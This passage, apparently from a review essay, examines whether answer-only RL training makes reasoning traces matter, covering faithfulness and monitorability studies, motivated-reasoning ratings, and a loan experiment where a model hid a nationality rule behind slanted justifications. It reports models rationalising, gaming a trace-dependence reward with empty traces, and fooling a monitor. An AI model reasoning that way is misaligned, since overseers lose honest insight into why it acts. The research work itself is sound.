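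Whether premise 1 holds depends as much on the questions as on the model. The strongest evidence for it comes from recall and simple judgments, but RLVR often uses multi-step math problems, where the reference policy may have no clear favorite answer. The most direct test would be to record the reference policy's answers to the training questions without a trace, then check which wrong answers it still favors when it writes one.

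## Does answer-only training make the answer depend less on the trace?

Probing a model before it writes a trace shows how settled its answer already is, but not whether answer-only training made it more settled. To find that out, researchers have to compare how much the same model's answers depend on its traces before and after training. Yu and colleagues did this for 40 kinds of puzzle.

### Causal importance and sufficiency

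Their first measure, causal importance, follows the probability of the answer as the trace gets longer. They cut a finished trace after its first token, then after its second, and so on, and make the model answer immediately each time. If $p_k$ is the probability of the model's original answer after $k$ tokens and $p_T$ is its probability after all $T$ tokens, then

$$\text{causal importance}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,\,p_T).$$

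JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two probabilities. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0, when the probabilities are equal, to 1, when one is 0 and the other is 1.

Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance of answering "the train" before it writes any trace, and that chance climbs steadily to 98 percent as it writes. The divergence starts at 0.07 and shrinks from there, so causal importance is below 0.07. If the trace instead raises the chance of answering "the bus" from 20 to 98 percent, the upper limit is 0.54. A trace can therefore affect the answer and still score near zero. In the first case, it cut the chance of answering "the bus" from 20 percent to 2.

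The second measure, sufficiency, tests whether a reader could recover the answer from the trace alone. Yu and colleagues delete the answer wherever it appears in the trace and ask another model, GPT-4o mini, to reach an answer by following what is left, once with the question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 otherwise.

If the timetable question had asked when the first vehicle arrives, GPT-4o mini could recover "9:10" from a trace that gives the train's departure and journey time, but not from remarks about traffic. Yu and colleagues call the measure permissive because a trace can pass without containing every step. The measure also requires only that the two attempts agree, so both can be wrong.

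### Results on 40 tasks

The puzzles came from ReasoningGym, a collection of more than 100 tasks that a program can generate and score. Yu and colleagues chose tasks that the model sometimes solved before training. Their main results are for Qwen2.5-3B, an instruction-tuned model that had not previously been trained with RLVR. They trained with GRPO, using 20,000 examples per task and allowing up to 1,024 tokens per trace.

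Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. At the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. These results count against the assumption that RLVR makes a model rely on its reasoning, but they don't show a general decline, because each measure fell on fewer than half of the tasks.

Tasks that started with low scores tended to end with low scores. The rank correlation between starting and final values was 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency. This fits the persistence claim better than the claim of increase, because the final traces depended partly on what the model wrote before training.

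To test whether the traces helped, Yu and colleagues trained the model again with instructions to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model trained to write traces was about 5 points less accurate than the one trained without them. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate.

Some traces contained no reasoning. Futoshiki is a puzzle in which the player fills a grid with numbers that satisfy inequality signs. After training, Qwen2.5-3B's trace for one such puzzle contained only the statement that the player needs to find the correct number for each cell. Llama 3.2-3B's futoshiki trace became "reasoning process here", the placeholder from the prompt's formatting instructions.

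The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B ended with low scores on most tasks. The 7B version did better on sufficiency, but its causal importance still ended near zero on some tasks. Yu and colleagues also tried Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by length or standard deviation, on five tasks. The traces looked much the same, so those two divisions probably don't explain why some of the text has little effect on the answer.

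### Where the trace came to matter more

The main exceptions were tasks on which training raised accuracy by more than 50 points, where sufficiency and causal importance both reliably increased. Sufficiency fell on 63 percent of the tasks with smaller accuracy gains. Across all the tasks, larger accuracy gains were associated with larger gains in sufficiency (a rank correlation of 0.57), but the correlation between accuracy gains and gains in causal importance was only 0.17 and not statistically significant.

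Training on the hardest level of the MATH competition problems also raised causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 11 to 56 percent. First guesses are rarely right on such problems, so useful working is more likely to be rewarded.

The example that Yu and colleagues print from this run shows that a more influential trace isn't always sound. The problem asks for the area between $y=|x|$ and $y=3-|x|$, which is a tilted square with an area of 4.5. The trained model's trace describes a triangle with the wrong corners that also has an area of 4.5. This may be a coincidence, or the model may have fitted the triangle to an answer it was already likely to give.

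*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) also shows that difficulty matters. Jia and Mu took questions that a model had answered correctly, put a mistake into one step of the trace, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. Gemma 2 9B then gave a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of cases on grade-school math, 22.3 percent on MMLU and 40.9 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Human annotators who checked a random sample put the BIG-Bench Hard figure at 24 percent, still the highest of the three.

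The inserted mistakes differed between the math questions and the other two sets, so the comparison within MMLU is cleaner. The same kinds of mistake led to wrong answers in 7.5 percent of cases in MMLU's high-school psychology questions and 53.7 percent in its global facts questions.

Jia and Mu also tested a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It followed the mistakes in only 2.7 to 16.8 percent of cases, depending on the dataset, although it was less accurate than Gemma on all three datasets. They suggest that its training made it better at checking and correcting the faulty step. They based this partly on labels from a language model, and human annotators found that these labels overcounted corrections. The model also learned by imitating an RL-trained model's traces, so this isn't a direct test of answer-only reward. Still, if the model did notice the mistakes, its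 low trace dependence was a sign of careful reasoning.

### Expert traces before training

Yu and colleagues tried two ways to make the traces matter more. One was to train the model on good traces before reinforcement learning. They chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero and collected step-by-step explanations from OpenAI's o3-mini. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to write these explanations, but not the final answers, and then ran reinforcement learning with the ordinary answer-only reward.

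| Expert traces | Causal importance at the end | Sufficiency at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy leveled off near 30 percent without expert traces and reached roughly 50 to 63 percent with larger numbers of them. Reasoning could therefore have helped on the tasks where training without a trace worked just as well, but the model rarely wrote helpful reasoning, and answer-only reward didn't change that. Once the model could write useful traces, training with the same reward preserved and often improved them.

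This is good evidence that a weak model can get stuck and that the reference policy matters. It also weakens the argument that answer-only reward inherently selects against evaluation, since the reward was the same in every run.

### Rewards for trace dependence

The other remedy adds either causal importance or sufficiency to the reward for a correct answer. When Yu and colleagues weighted the two parts of the reward equally, both measures rose whichever one they rewarded, and accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary RLVR. To check that the model wasn't just copying the question into its trace, they also scored sufficiency after deleting any paraphrase of the question, and the gains remained.

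A model could increase a reward for causal importance without reasoning better, though. The reward rises with the difference between the answer's probability early in the trace and at the end, and a model could widen that difference by becoming less certain at the start and stating its answer in the last line. In one printed example, a model trained with this reward had to find the fewest swaps that make a string of ones and zeros alternate. It filled two lists with unexplained numbers and concluded that the answer was 557. The final answer may depend heavily on such a trace even though the trace is useless as reasoning.

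Other attempts to reward dependence have gone less well. *Why2Speak* added a reward for it when training models to act or abstain, but even the quantity it rewarded didn't improve, probably because the model's decisions already depended more on whether there was a trace than on its content, so the reward gave little incentive to use that content. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, gave credit only when the answer was correct and the trace supported it, but training collapsed onto shortcuts. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) changes the policy update instead of the reward, and reports that traces then reveal more of the shortcuts a model uses.

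The sufficiency reward also requires another model to read the trace during training, which is what OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies are meant to prevent.

### Scoring the quality of images

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, studied models that judge image quality, a task that has no exact answer as a puzzle does. The models look at an image, describe its quality in a trace and then score it. The reward compared the scores with average human ratings and ignored the content of the trace. One version rewarded scores close to the human rating, and the other rewarded ranking pairs of images as people did.

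They then kept the image in view but replaced the model's trace with one it had written about a different image. They measured accuracy by rank correlation, which is 1 when the model orders the images exactly as people do and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated. These are the results on KADID-10k, a set of artificially distorted photographs:

| Model | With its own trace | With another image's trace |
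|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 7B | 0.601 | 0.053 |
| Trained for close scores, 7B | 0.893 | 0.809 |
| Trained for correct ranking, 7B | 0.931 | 0.920 |
| Untrained, 32B | 0.576 | −0.038 |
| Trained for close scores, 32B | 0.819 | 0.393 |

The untrained models mostly scored the image described in the trace. Training led the 7B models to mostly score the actual input image instead, while the 32B model moved in that direction but remained far more dependent on its trace. The change carried over to new images. Two 7B models trained on a different set of photographs lost only 0.065 and 0.010 on KADID-10k when given the wrong trace.

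The swap measures how easily a wrong trace misleads the model, not whether the model needs a trace. When Li and colleagues replaced the traces with meaningless filler of the same length, the untrained 7B model's correlation rose slightly, from 0.601 to about 0.65, and the trained models' correlations hardly changed. So even before training, the 7B model scored images at least as well without the content of its trace. Part of the drop in dependence is also an improvement, because a model that has the image should ignore a description of a different one.

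Training also made the 7B models' traces more informative. When the untrained 7B model used traces that the trained models had written about the same images, its correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.876 or 0.861, depending on the reward. But the trained 7B models did almost as well with the untrained model's traces as with their own, at 0.879 and 0.909, so they had come to rely less on the traces. At 32B, the trained model's correlation fell from 0.819 to 0.659 when it used the untrained model's traces, so its own traces still helped.

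The traces may have improved, even if the scores hardly used them, because both draw on the model's impression of the image, so a better impression improves both. Uniform credit could also help, because it reinforces accurate descriptions that tend to appear alongside accurate scores. Neither explanation involves the model using the trace to justify a score. Li and colleagues add that their results concern how the model uses the trace when it answers, and that the trace may still have helped it learn.

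In a separate experiment, they added an irrelevant sentence to each prompt and repeated it eight times for most of the highly rated images in training. The model learned to give higher scores when the sentence was repeated. When they reversed the pattern at test time, the model's correlation was 0.594, compared with 0.825 for a model trained with the repetitions assigned at random. Answer-only reward had reinforced a way of scoring images that didn't depend on their quality.

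### Faithfulness during training

Researchers who study faithfulness often plant a similar cue, such as a hint at the answer, and check whether the trace mentions it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) is an early study of how the rate of such mentions changes during answer-only training. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) reports that in this study and a later one from OpenAI, traces often became more revealing early in training, and then the improvement stopped or partly reversed.

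Xiong and colleagues examined this pattern by training two small reasoning models on different kinds of data. They had another language model read the traces and try to tell whether a hint had influenced each answer. They scored the traces by multiplying the share of influenced answers that this model correctly identified by the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly identified.

With math data, this score rose by 0.11 in the first 300 training steps and then fell by 0.04. With science data, it rose by 0.06 and then stayed level. With a mixture of all the training data, it rose by 0.15 and then by another 0.09. The early gains use the best result from the first 300 steps, so chance variation probably inflates them somewhat.

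The gains didn't seem to come from using the trace more. Higher-scoring models attended more to the prompt while reasoning and while answering, and they usually attended less to the trace while answering. Their responses also varied less, which may have made them easier to read. However, attention doesn't directly measure influence. In the larger model, the checkpoints with more revealing traces were also more likely to change their answer when the researchers altered the conclusion at the end of a trace.

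Xiong and colleagues found the smallest gains after training on hard problems, with an average score of 0.21 compared with 0.39 after easy ones. This may be because the smaller model they used for this test solved so few of the hard problems that training changed little. Both models' traces were also more revealing on easier test questions. This is compatible with Jia and Mu's finding that answers depend less on the trace when a question is easy, because a trace can mention a hint without affecting the answer.

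Studies that define faithfulness differently are no more encouraging. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* found that faithfulness often declined in image-and-text models as reinforcement learning went on. *FaithRL* (2026) measures the share of reasoning steps that the evidence supports. Ordinary GRPO didn't meaningfully raise this share, while a method that gave credit for individual steps raised it from 51.4 to 82.5 percent.

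### Idle text and one-sided text

None of these measures shows whether a trace argues for one side. Text that doesn't affect the answer can be a placeholder, a restatement of the question or even a balanced comparison. The results of Yu and colleagues therefore support the claim that the trace is irrelevant to the answer on some tasks, but they provide little evidence about whether answer-only training increases one-sided argument.

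Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, offer two tests that help to separate kinds of idle text. Necessity compares the probability of the answer with and without the trace:

$$\text{necessity}=\frac{\log p_{\text{with}}-\log p_{\text{without}}}{-(\log p_{\text{with}}+\log p_{\text{without}})}.$$

Substantivity uses the same formula but replaces the trace with an equally long one from an unrelated task. If a trace scores high on necessity and low on substantivity, the model needs to write something before it answers, but the content doesn't matter. The model may be using the extra tokens to compute the answer internally.

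These tests still can't distinguish justifying from weighing. The table below applies necessity and causal importance to four made-up traces for the timetable question. In the last row, the train leaves at 9:05, so the bus arrives first.

| Trace | Probability of its answer, without and with the trace | Upper limit on causal importance | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder text | 80%, 80% | 0 | 0 |
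| Argues for the train | 80%, 98% | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| Calculates both arrivals and picks the train | 80%, 98% | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| Calculates both arrivals and picks the bus | 20%, 98% | 0.54 | 0.98 |

The second and third traces get the same scores on both measures, although one is one-sided and the other compares the options. Their causal importance is close to the placeholder's, but their necessity is close to that of the calculation that overturned the model's first impression. The measures differ because necessity uses ratios of logarithms, which makes it very sensitive to changes near certainty.

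Liu and colleagues call reasoning post-hoc when the model didn't need it to reach the answer. They produced an example by putting the correct answer in the prompt and training a model to write out a sound solution. The model had the answer before it wrote the trace, but the trace was still a complete and correct derivation, and it wasn't one-sided.

Yu and colleagues used a language model to check their traces for concrete steps, explicit calculations and varied wording, but not for one-sidedness, and a one-sided argument can have all three of those features.

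## Does answer-only training teach models to argue for a fixed conclusion?

Howe and Carroll tested for one-sided reasoning more directly, by having a language model rate traces for motivated reasoning. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to favor one kind of answer, gave it written principles that called for the opposite, and tracked how its reasoning changed over ten rounds of training.

### Training a preference

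Howe and Carroll trained five models, each on a different task, using three sets of about 300 questions each. The first set offers a choice between a safe option with a guaranteed middling result and a risky option that could turn out better or worse. The second offers a reward now or a larger one later. They trained a separate model for each of these four options and always rewarded it for recommending that option. The fifth model, trained on the third set, learned to comply with harmful requests.

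In every round, the model wrote 16 responses to each training question. On the choice tasks, a response scored 1 if it recommended the rewarded option and 0 otherwise. For harmful requests, another copy of Llama rated compliance from 1 to 10. Howe and Carroll then kept only the highest- and lowest-scoring responses and trained the model on them with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which makes the better response more likely and the worse one less likely, relative to a reference policy. As in GRPO, the update covers the whole response, including the trace.

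Scores of 0 and 1 produce many ties, which Howe and Carroll broke arbitrarily. If nine of the 16 responses recommend the safe option, any of the nine can become the better response, regardless of the reasoning in its trace. Training on the choice tasks could therefore favor one-sided traces only if those traces led to the rewarded option more often.

Answer-only training probably did teach the models to argue for a fixed conclusion. Suppose a question offers a choice between a certain $40 and a coin flip for $100, and only the safe choice is rewarded. A trace that compares the average payoffs ends with the coin flip, which is worth $50 on average, and scores 0. If the certain amount is $60, the same method leads to the safe option and scores 1. In the real questions, too, the risky option sometimes has the higher average payoff and sometimes the lower. If the split were even, comparing payoffs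 would earn the reward half the time, while arguing for safety would earn it every time.

Premise 4 therefore holds almost by design. In the earlier break-even example, justifying did better than evaluating once the favored answer was right on more than 79 percent of questions. Here, the rewarded side counts as right on every question. Answer keys for math problems differ because the correct answer changes with the question.

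### Rating the traces

For the test, Howe and Carroll put the principles, which they call a constitution, in each model's prompt. For example, they asked the model trained for safety to take risks, and the model trained on harmful requests to consider the user's intent and the possible harm. As training went on, all five models followed their principles less often.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite then read the principles, the question and the trace, and rated the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). Its instructions listed warning signs such as logical jumps and vague statements. The average rating rose over training on all five tasks. In one trace, the model argued that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would anger people and so raise awareness of racism. Motivated reasoning sometimes led a small automated monitor to approve answers it would otherwise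 have flagged.

To check the judge, one of the two researchers rated 50 traces from the eighth round of the model trained to prefer immediate rewards. The researcher's rating matched the judge's exactly in 27 cases and was within a point of it in 46. When Howe and Carroll grouped the ratings into 1–2 and 3–5, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.80 out of a maximum of 1. This is strong agreement, though the check covers only one round of one task.

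A human's and a judge's ratings can also agree when the scale measures the wrong thing. The fall in fully genuine reasoning closely tracked the fall in answers that followed the principles. A trace that defends a forbidden answer has to explain the principles away, which is easy to notice. A trace that argues just as one-sidedly for a permitted answer might get a 1. One useful control, which Howe and Carroll don't report, would be to give the safety-trained model principles that also favor safety and have a judge rate whether its traces still become more one-sided as training goes on.

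### A new preference or a new habit?

The ratings come only from prompts where the principles conflict with the trained preference. Howe and Carroll didn't rate the traces the models wrote during training, when no principles were present, so the experiment doesn't show that those traces became more one-sided.

The order of steps in the prompt may also have contributed. On the four choice tasks, the main version asked the model to say what it thought the correct response was, then work through the principles, then answer. Howe and Carroll reply that the model could see the principles from the start, so it could have named a permitted option first. That is a fair reply to the charge that the prompt forced the model to break the principles, but the prompt still put the verdict before the reasons, and one-sided writing is most likely in that order.

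Models followed the principles more often on average when a stricter prompt simply told them to do so. In most settings, they still followed the principles less and showed more motivated reasoning over training, but the changes were less smooth. Motivated reasoning also rose in the harmful-request task, which never used the verdict-first design, so the order of the prompt can't be the whole explanation.

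The training clearly changed which answer Llama favored. A larger uncertainty is whether it also changed how Llama reasons once it favors an answer. When Cox and colleagues steered models toward wrong answers, the models often invented supporting facts, although nobody had trained them to do so. Llama may have had the same tendency before the training, which may only have given it different answers to defend. In that case, the result would support the claim of persistence better than the claim of increase. An experimenter could test this by steering or instructing the untrained model to favor the same answers and comparing its traces with the trained model's.

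The experiment was also small. Howe and Carroll ran each version once, so they report no error bars, and each test set had about 60 questions. They left many other training runs and prompts out of the paper. All the results come from one 8-billion-parameter model on tasks it could do without a reasoning trace. Howe and Carroll suggest that tasks that need a trace might produce less motivated reasoning.

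Apparently no one has yet repeated the experiment on a larger model or with GRPO.

### Loans decided by nationality

An earlier experiment examined the training task itself, without the conflicting principles. *Do models say what they learn?*, a forum post from no later than April 2025, describes the research as preliminary and below the standard of a publication. The experiment used GRPO to train Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to approve or reject loan applications. The prompt asked the model to judge whether each applicant was likely to repay, but the reward depended on a hidden rule, which in the main run was to approve every Canadian and reject every American.

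After training, the model followed the rule on about 99.5 percent of 2,000 new applications. It mentioned nationality in 44 percent of its traces, compared with 43 percent before training, usually while restating the application. It never gave nationality as a reason.

Instead, the traces look a lot like justification. Two applications for a $5,000 loan differed only in the applicant's nationality. Both described a 65-year-old administrator who earns $63,265 a year and spends $64,355. In the Canadian's trace, the model called the deficit a minor concern and the loan small compared with the applicant's income. In the American's, it called the risk of default relatively high and the loan a significant portion of income.

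The slanted reasoning also affected the decision. The researchers took 1,200 responses whose traces didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in the prompt, kept the old trace and asked for a new recommendation. About 85 percent of the recommendations stayed the same, so the model mostly followed the trace even when the rule now required the opposite. A reader commented that the model may still have decided before writing and used the trace to store its decision. Both can be true, in which case the trace would be one-sided but still affect the recommendation.

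As in Howe and Carroll's experiment, weighing the evidence fairly didn't help earn the reward. Income and expenses were unrelated to the correct answer, so an honest assessment of the finances would have been right about half the time. Arguing for Canadians and against Americans would nearly always have led to the correct answer.

The researchers also tried rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and net income. For each rule, they checked whether citing the relevant attribute correlated with correct answers before training. Training tended to make the model cite the attribute more if citing it correlated with correct answers, and less if it correlated with wrong ones. The formula for expected advantage predicts this pattern, but the changes were modest. The formula can also explain why the model never mentioned nationality, since a reason that the model never gives can't be rewarded.

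The model could cite the deciding attribute and still reason unfairly. When the rule was to approve applicants who spent more than they earned, the model often discussed their finances openly. It dismissed a deficit of $940 as insignificant and treated a surplus of $90 as a reason to worry about further debt. The language model that judged the traces counted these as citing the attribute, and because it read one trace at a time, it couldn't detect the double standard.

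I think the pairs are better evidence of one-sidedness than Howe and Carroll's ratings, because a reader can see the same fact used in opposite ways. To measure one-sidedness, an experimenter could write many pairs that differ only in nationality and count how often the traces describe the same finances differently, before and after training. The post includes only one pair, from after training. Training must have taught the model to slant its reasoning by nationality, but the untrained model may have slanted its traces just as much toward verdicts it had reached for other reasons.

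The model's earlier training may also explain why it didn't state its reason, since developers train chat models to avoid open discrimination. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) compared two larger models on loan approvals: QwQ-32B, which had RLVR, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had supervised training. Both had racial or ethnic biases that their reasoning didn't mention. This suggests that RLVR doesn't reliably lead models to mention such biases, but it doesn't show whether RLVR made the traces more one-sided.

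### Ordinary training on correct answers

Hidden rules and fixed preferences are unusual rewards, and no published study seems to have rated how one-sided a model's traces are before and after answer-only training with a normal answer key. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, because it counted disagreements within the trace throughout training.

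The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a model with no instruction tuning, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Correctness made up 90 percent of the reward and format the other 10 percent. Over 250 steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 percent.

Another language model counted conflicts of perspective, where the trace contradicts or corrects itself, as in "Wait, that can't be right". These became more frequent during training, although the reward did not directly target them or shifts to a different approach. Those shifts increased until about step 160, then declined as the model came to need fewer of them.

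This is the opposite of what we would expect if answer-only training increased justification, but Countdown is a poor task for detecting justification. A first guess is almost always wrong and can be quickly checked with arithmetic, so supporters and critics of the claim would both expect the reward to favor testing guesses here.

A task that depends more on judgment gave a different result. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to compare research ideas. One model stopped writing any reasoning partway through training but still received the reward for correct format. Another wrote shorter and shorter traces. A third, which had first learned from written examples of reasoning, kept producing coherent traces. The last two reached about 71 percent accuracy. Training sometimes removed reasoning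 when it added little, which supports the claim that reasoning is irrelevant more than the claim that training teaches models to argue for one side.

Counting words that suggest checking doesn't show whether a model is evaluating its answer or defending it, either. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that these words became more common when a 4-billion-parameter model was trained using GRPO with rewards for correct answers and format. The increase occurred both before and after the correct answer first appeared in the trace. The earlier checks may have helped find the answer, but the later ones could only confirm it or replace it with a wrong one. *First Try Matters* (2025) likewise finds that most reflections in reasoning models' traces leave the candidate answer unchanged. But a sound check of a right answer also leaves it unchanged,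 so frequent confirmation doesn't prove bias.

### Comparing finished models

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to rating justification directly, though it compares finished models rather than stages of training. The researchers had GPT-4o label traces from 15 models for "post-hoc rationalization", defined as reasoning reverse-engineered from the answer. Some of the models were trained to write long traces ("thinking models"), and most of the others had ordinary instruction tuning.

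| Test | Thinking models | Comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 33.1% | 34.8% |
| MATH-500 (math) | 22.9% | 14.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 40.0% | 23.2% |
| VisualPuzzles (images) | 79.1% | 61.2% |
| MathVista (images and math) | 35.1% | 48.7% |
| MMMU (images and knowledge) | 47.9% | 51.7% |

GPT-4o labeled the thinking models' traces as rationalization clearly more often on three tests and less often on the rest, so there is no general trend. The label is also hard to interpret, because GPT-4o saw the correct answer and may have been labeling bad reasoning of any kind. Only about a quarter of the text-only traces it labeled as rationalization ended in the correct answer, compared with 76 percent of the others. Mistakes can't explain every difference, though. On MMLU-Pro, both groups were about 51 percent accurate, but the thinking models still got the label much more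 often.

Among the text-only traces, those labeled as rationalization were more likely than the others to contain expressions of uncertainty (47 against 15 percent) and self-corrections (34 against 20 percent). A judge can therefore see a trace as working backward from its answer even when it contains doubts and corrections, which is a reason for caution about the conflicts that Kim and colleagues counted.

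Finished models also differ in their supervised training, not only in their reinforcement learning. Nyandwi and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo-3-7B that had been through supervised training but not yet RLVR. The version trained to write long traces corrected itself in 34.5 percent of responses, compared with 1 percent for the ordinary version. Much of the apparent effect of answer-only reward in a finished thinking model may therefore come from the traces it learned to imitate beforehand.

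## When has answer-only reward produced real evaluation?

Studying DAPO-Qwen-32B avoids the confusion that imitated traces cause, because the model was trained from the base model Qwen2.5-32B with answer-only reward and without first being given long traces to copy. Wen and colleagues compared the two models to test whether this training had improved the reasoning or only the answers.

### Counting only sound solutions

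The usual measure, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K sampled responses has the right answer. RLVR raises Pass@1, but when K is large, the base model often matches or outperforms the RLVR-trained model. Yang Yue and colleagues therefore suggested in 2025 that RLVR only makes existing reasoning easier to sample.

Wen and colleagues reply that the base model often gets the right answer through flawed reasoning, and that a large K rewards such luck. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 tries about 64 percent of the time. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts a response only if a judge model also accepts its reasoning. If $D$ of $G$ sampled responses have both a right answer and sound reasoning, then

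$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K=1-\binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}.$$

The fraction is the chance that a random selection of K responses misses all $D$ of them. Suppose 8 of 1,024 responses have the right answer, but only one of those 8 reaches it through sound reasoning. Pass@128 is then about 66 percent, while CoT-Pass@128 is 12.5 percent.

On AIME 2024 and 2025, DAPO-Qwen-32B stayed clearly ahead of its base model on this measure at every K up to 1,024. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because the base model's training ended before those problems came out. On two easier sets, MATH-500 and AMC23, the base model found sound solutions within a few tries, and the gap was small. DAPO-Qwen-32B showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

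Wen and colleagues also repeated the DAPO training and used the judge to assess traces during the run. Their model reached about 44 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent in the original. Among responses with right answers, the share with sound reasoning rose from the first steps and kept rising, on both easy and hard training questions. Because this result follows a model through actual training, it is better evidence than the simulation in *FAPO*, where the share of flawed reasoning hardly changed.

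The improvement was incomplete, though. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easy training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those correct responses still contained flawed reasoning. This may be because GRPO provides no training signal when every answer in a group is right, so it doesn't discourage flawed reasoning that reliably reaches the right answer.

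The judge, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, checked each trace several times for correctness but not for whether it weighed alternatives. Asked whether 91 is prime, a model that already favors "no" can write that 7 × 13 = 91, which is a complete proof but argues for only one side. A trace that compares three methods and makes an error in one might fail. CoT-Pass@K should still exclude traces with the kind of justification in the timetable example, since remarks about traffic don't establish which vehicle arrives first.

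### A task that requires a trace

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a puzzle about two chains of points. The model sees the links of both chains in arbitrary order, plus a starting point, and must name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. With the links F→C, A→D, B→F and D→E and the starting point B, the model has to go from B to F to C.

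They prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) with a fixed number of layers can't reliably solve this for long chains without writing intermediate points. The reward depends only on the last point, so a trace that moves back and forth along the right chain gets the same reward as one that goes straight to the end.

Training nevertheless leads a small transformer to go straight to the end, provided that enough of the questions are simple. Let $n$ be the length of each chain and $c$ the share of training questions that start within some fixed number of links from the end. If $c$ is above zero, then after a training time of order

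$$\frac{n^2}{c\,\varepsilon^2}$$

every step follows the chain forward with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, even on questions harder than those in training. But if every training question starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model hardly changes until the training time grows exponentially with $n$.

After one bad jump, to a distant point or to the other chain, the model is equally likely to finish at either end, so the reward no longer reflects its earlier good steps. If each step has a 90 percent chance of following the chain and otherwise makes such a jump, a model two links from the end is right 90.5 percent of the time, and raising that chance to 91 percent adds 0.9 percentage points. A hundred links away, the model is right 50.001 percent of the time, and the same improvement adds about 0.003 points. Better steps therefore raise the reward noticeably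 on short questions, and the model can then use those steps on long ones.

The theorem covers a simplified one-layer transformer that starts out slightly more likely to step forward than backward. It also requires that the training data contain no questions of intermediate length, a condition Ran-Milo and colleagues consider an artifact of the proof. They tested the idea on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with systems of equations, where complexity measures how much reasoning the answer takes. The reward depended on the answer and its format.

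| Complexity of the training questions | Accuracy at complexity 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

Simple questions still helped when the number of difficulty levels and the share of the hardest questions were held constant, but training on very simple questions alone failed.

This condition is compatible with the earlier finding that easy questions favor justification. "Simple" here means that the answer takes few steps to reach, not that a first guess is usually right. In the chain puzzle, the two ends are equally likely to be the answer at every difficulty.

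The trained transformer follows one chain and ignores the other, so it doesn't deliberate in the everyday sense. As in the two arrival sums, the working in its trace determines the answer.

### Valid and invalid shortcuts

Answer-only reward could also teach a model to write invalid steps that still reach the right answer. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built a task in which a program can check every step. A small transformer learns rewriting rules such as "ae becomes c" and "bc becomes a", then has to shrink a long string to a single target symbol. The reward depends only on the right final symbol and a readable format, not on whether the steps in between obey the rules.

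Some strings need too many single steps to fit within the 256-token limit, so the model needs shortcuts. For example, turning "bae" into "a" is valid because it combines the two rules above. Under GRPO, valid shortcuts became more common than single steps after about 12,500 iterations, and invalid ones stayed rare. A token limit can favor traces that justify an answer, but in this case it favored valid shortcuts.

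Rejection fine-tuning, which imitates successful responses much as STaR did, improved faster than GRPO at first, then leveled off and produced many more invalid steps. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain that GRPO makes any kind of step less likely if it is more common in failures than in successes on the same question, whereas rejection fine-tuning copies whatever a successful response contains. This can't be the whole explanation. If invalid steps make success less likely, they are rarer among successful responses, so imitating those responses should reduce invalid steps on average too.

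The paper is also inconsistent about the model's input. The main text mentions only the string, but an appendix includes the target symbol as well. If the target is hidden, an invalid step will usually lead to the wrong symbol and lose the reward. But the scarcity of invalid steps is harder to explain if the model was given the target, since it could have jumped straight to it.

A second experiment trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. After supervised training on single steps, the model rarely solved circuits too long for the token limit, even in 1,024 tries. After GRPO, it solved 57 of 160 within 16 tries, and every success used at least one valid shortcut. It also used one shortcut that nobody had demonstrated or required, and applied it correctly on 7 of 9 circuits.

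### Self-checking and staged disagreement

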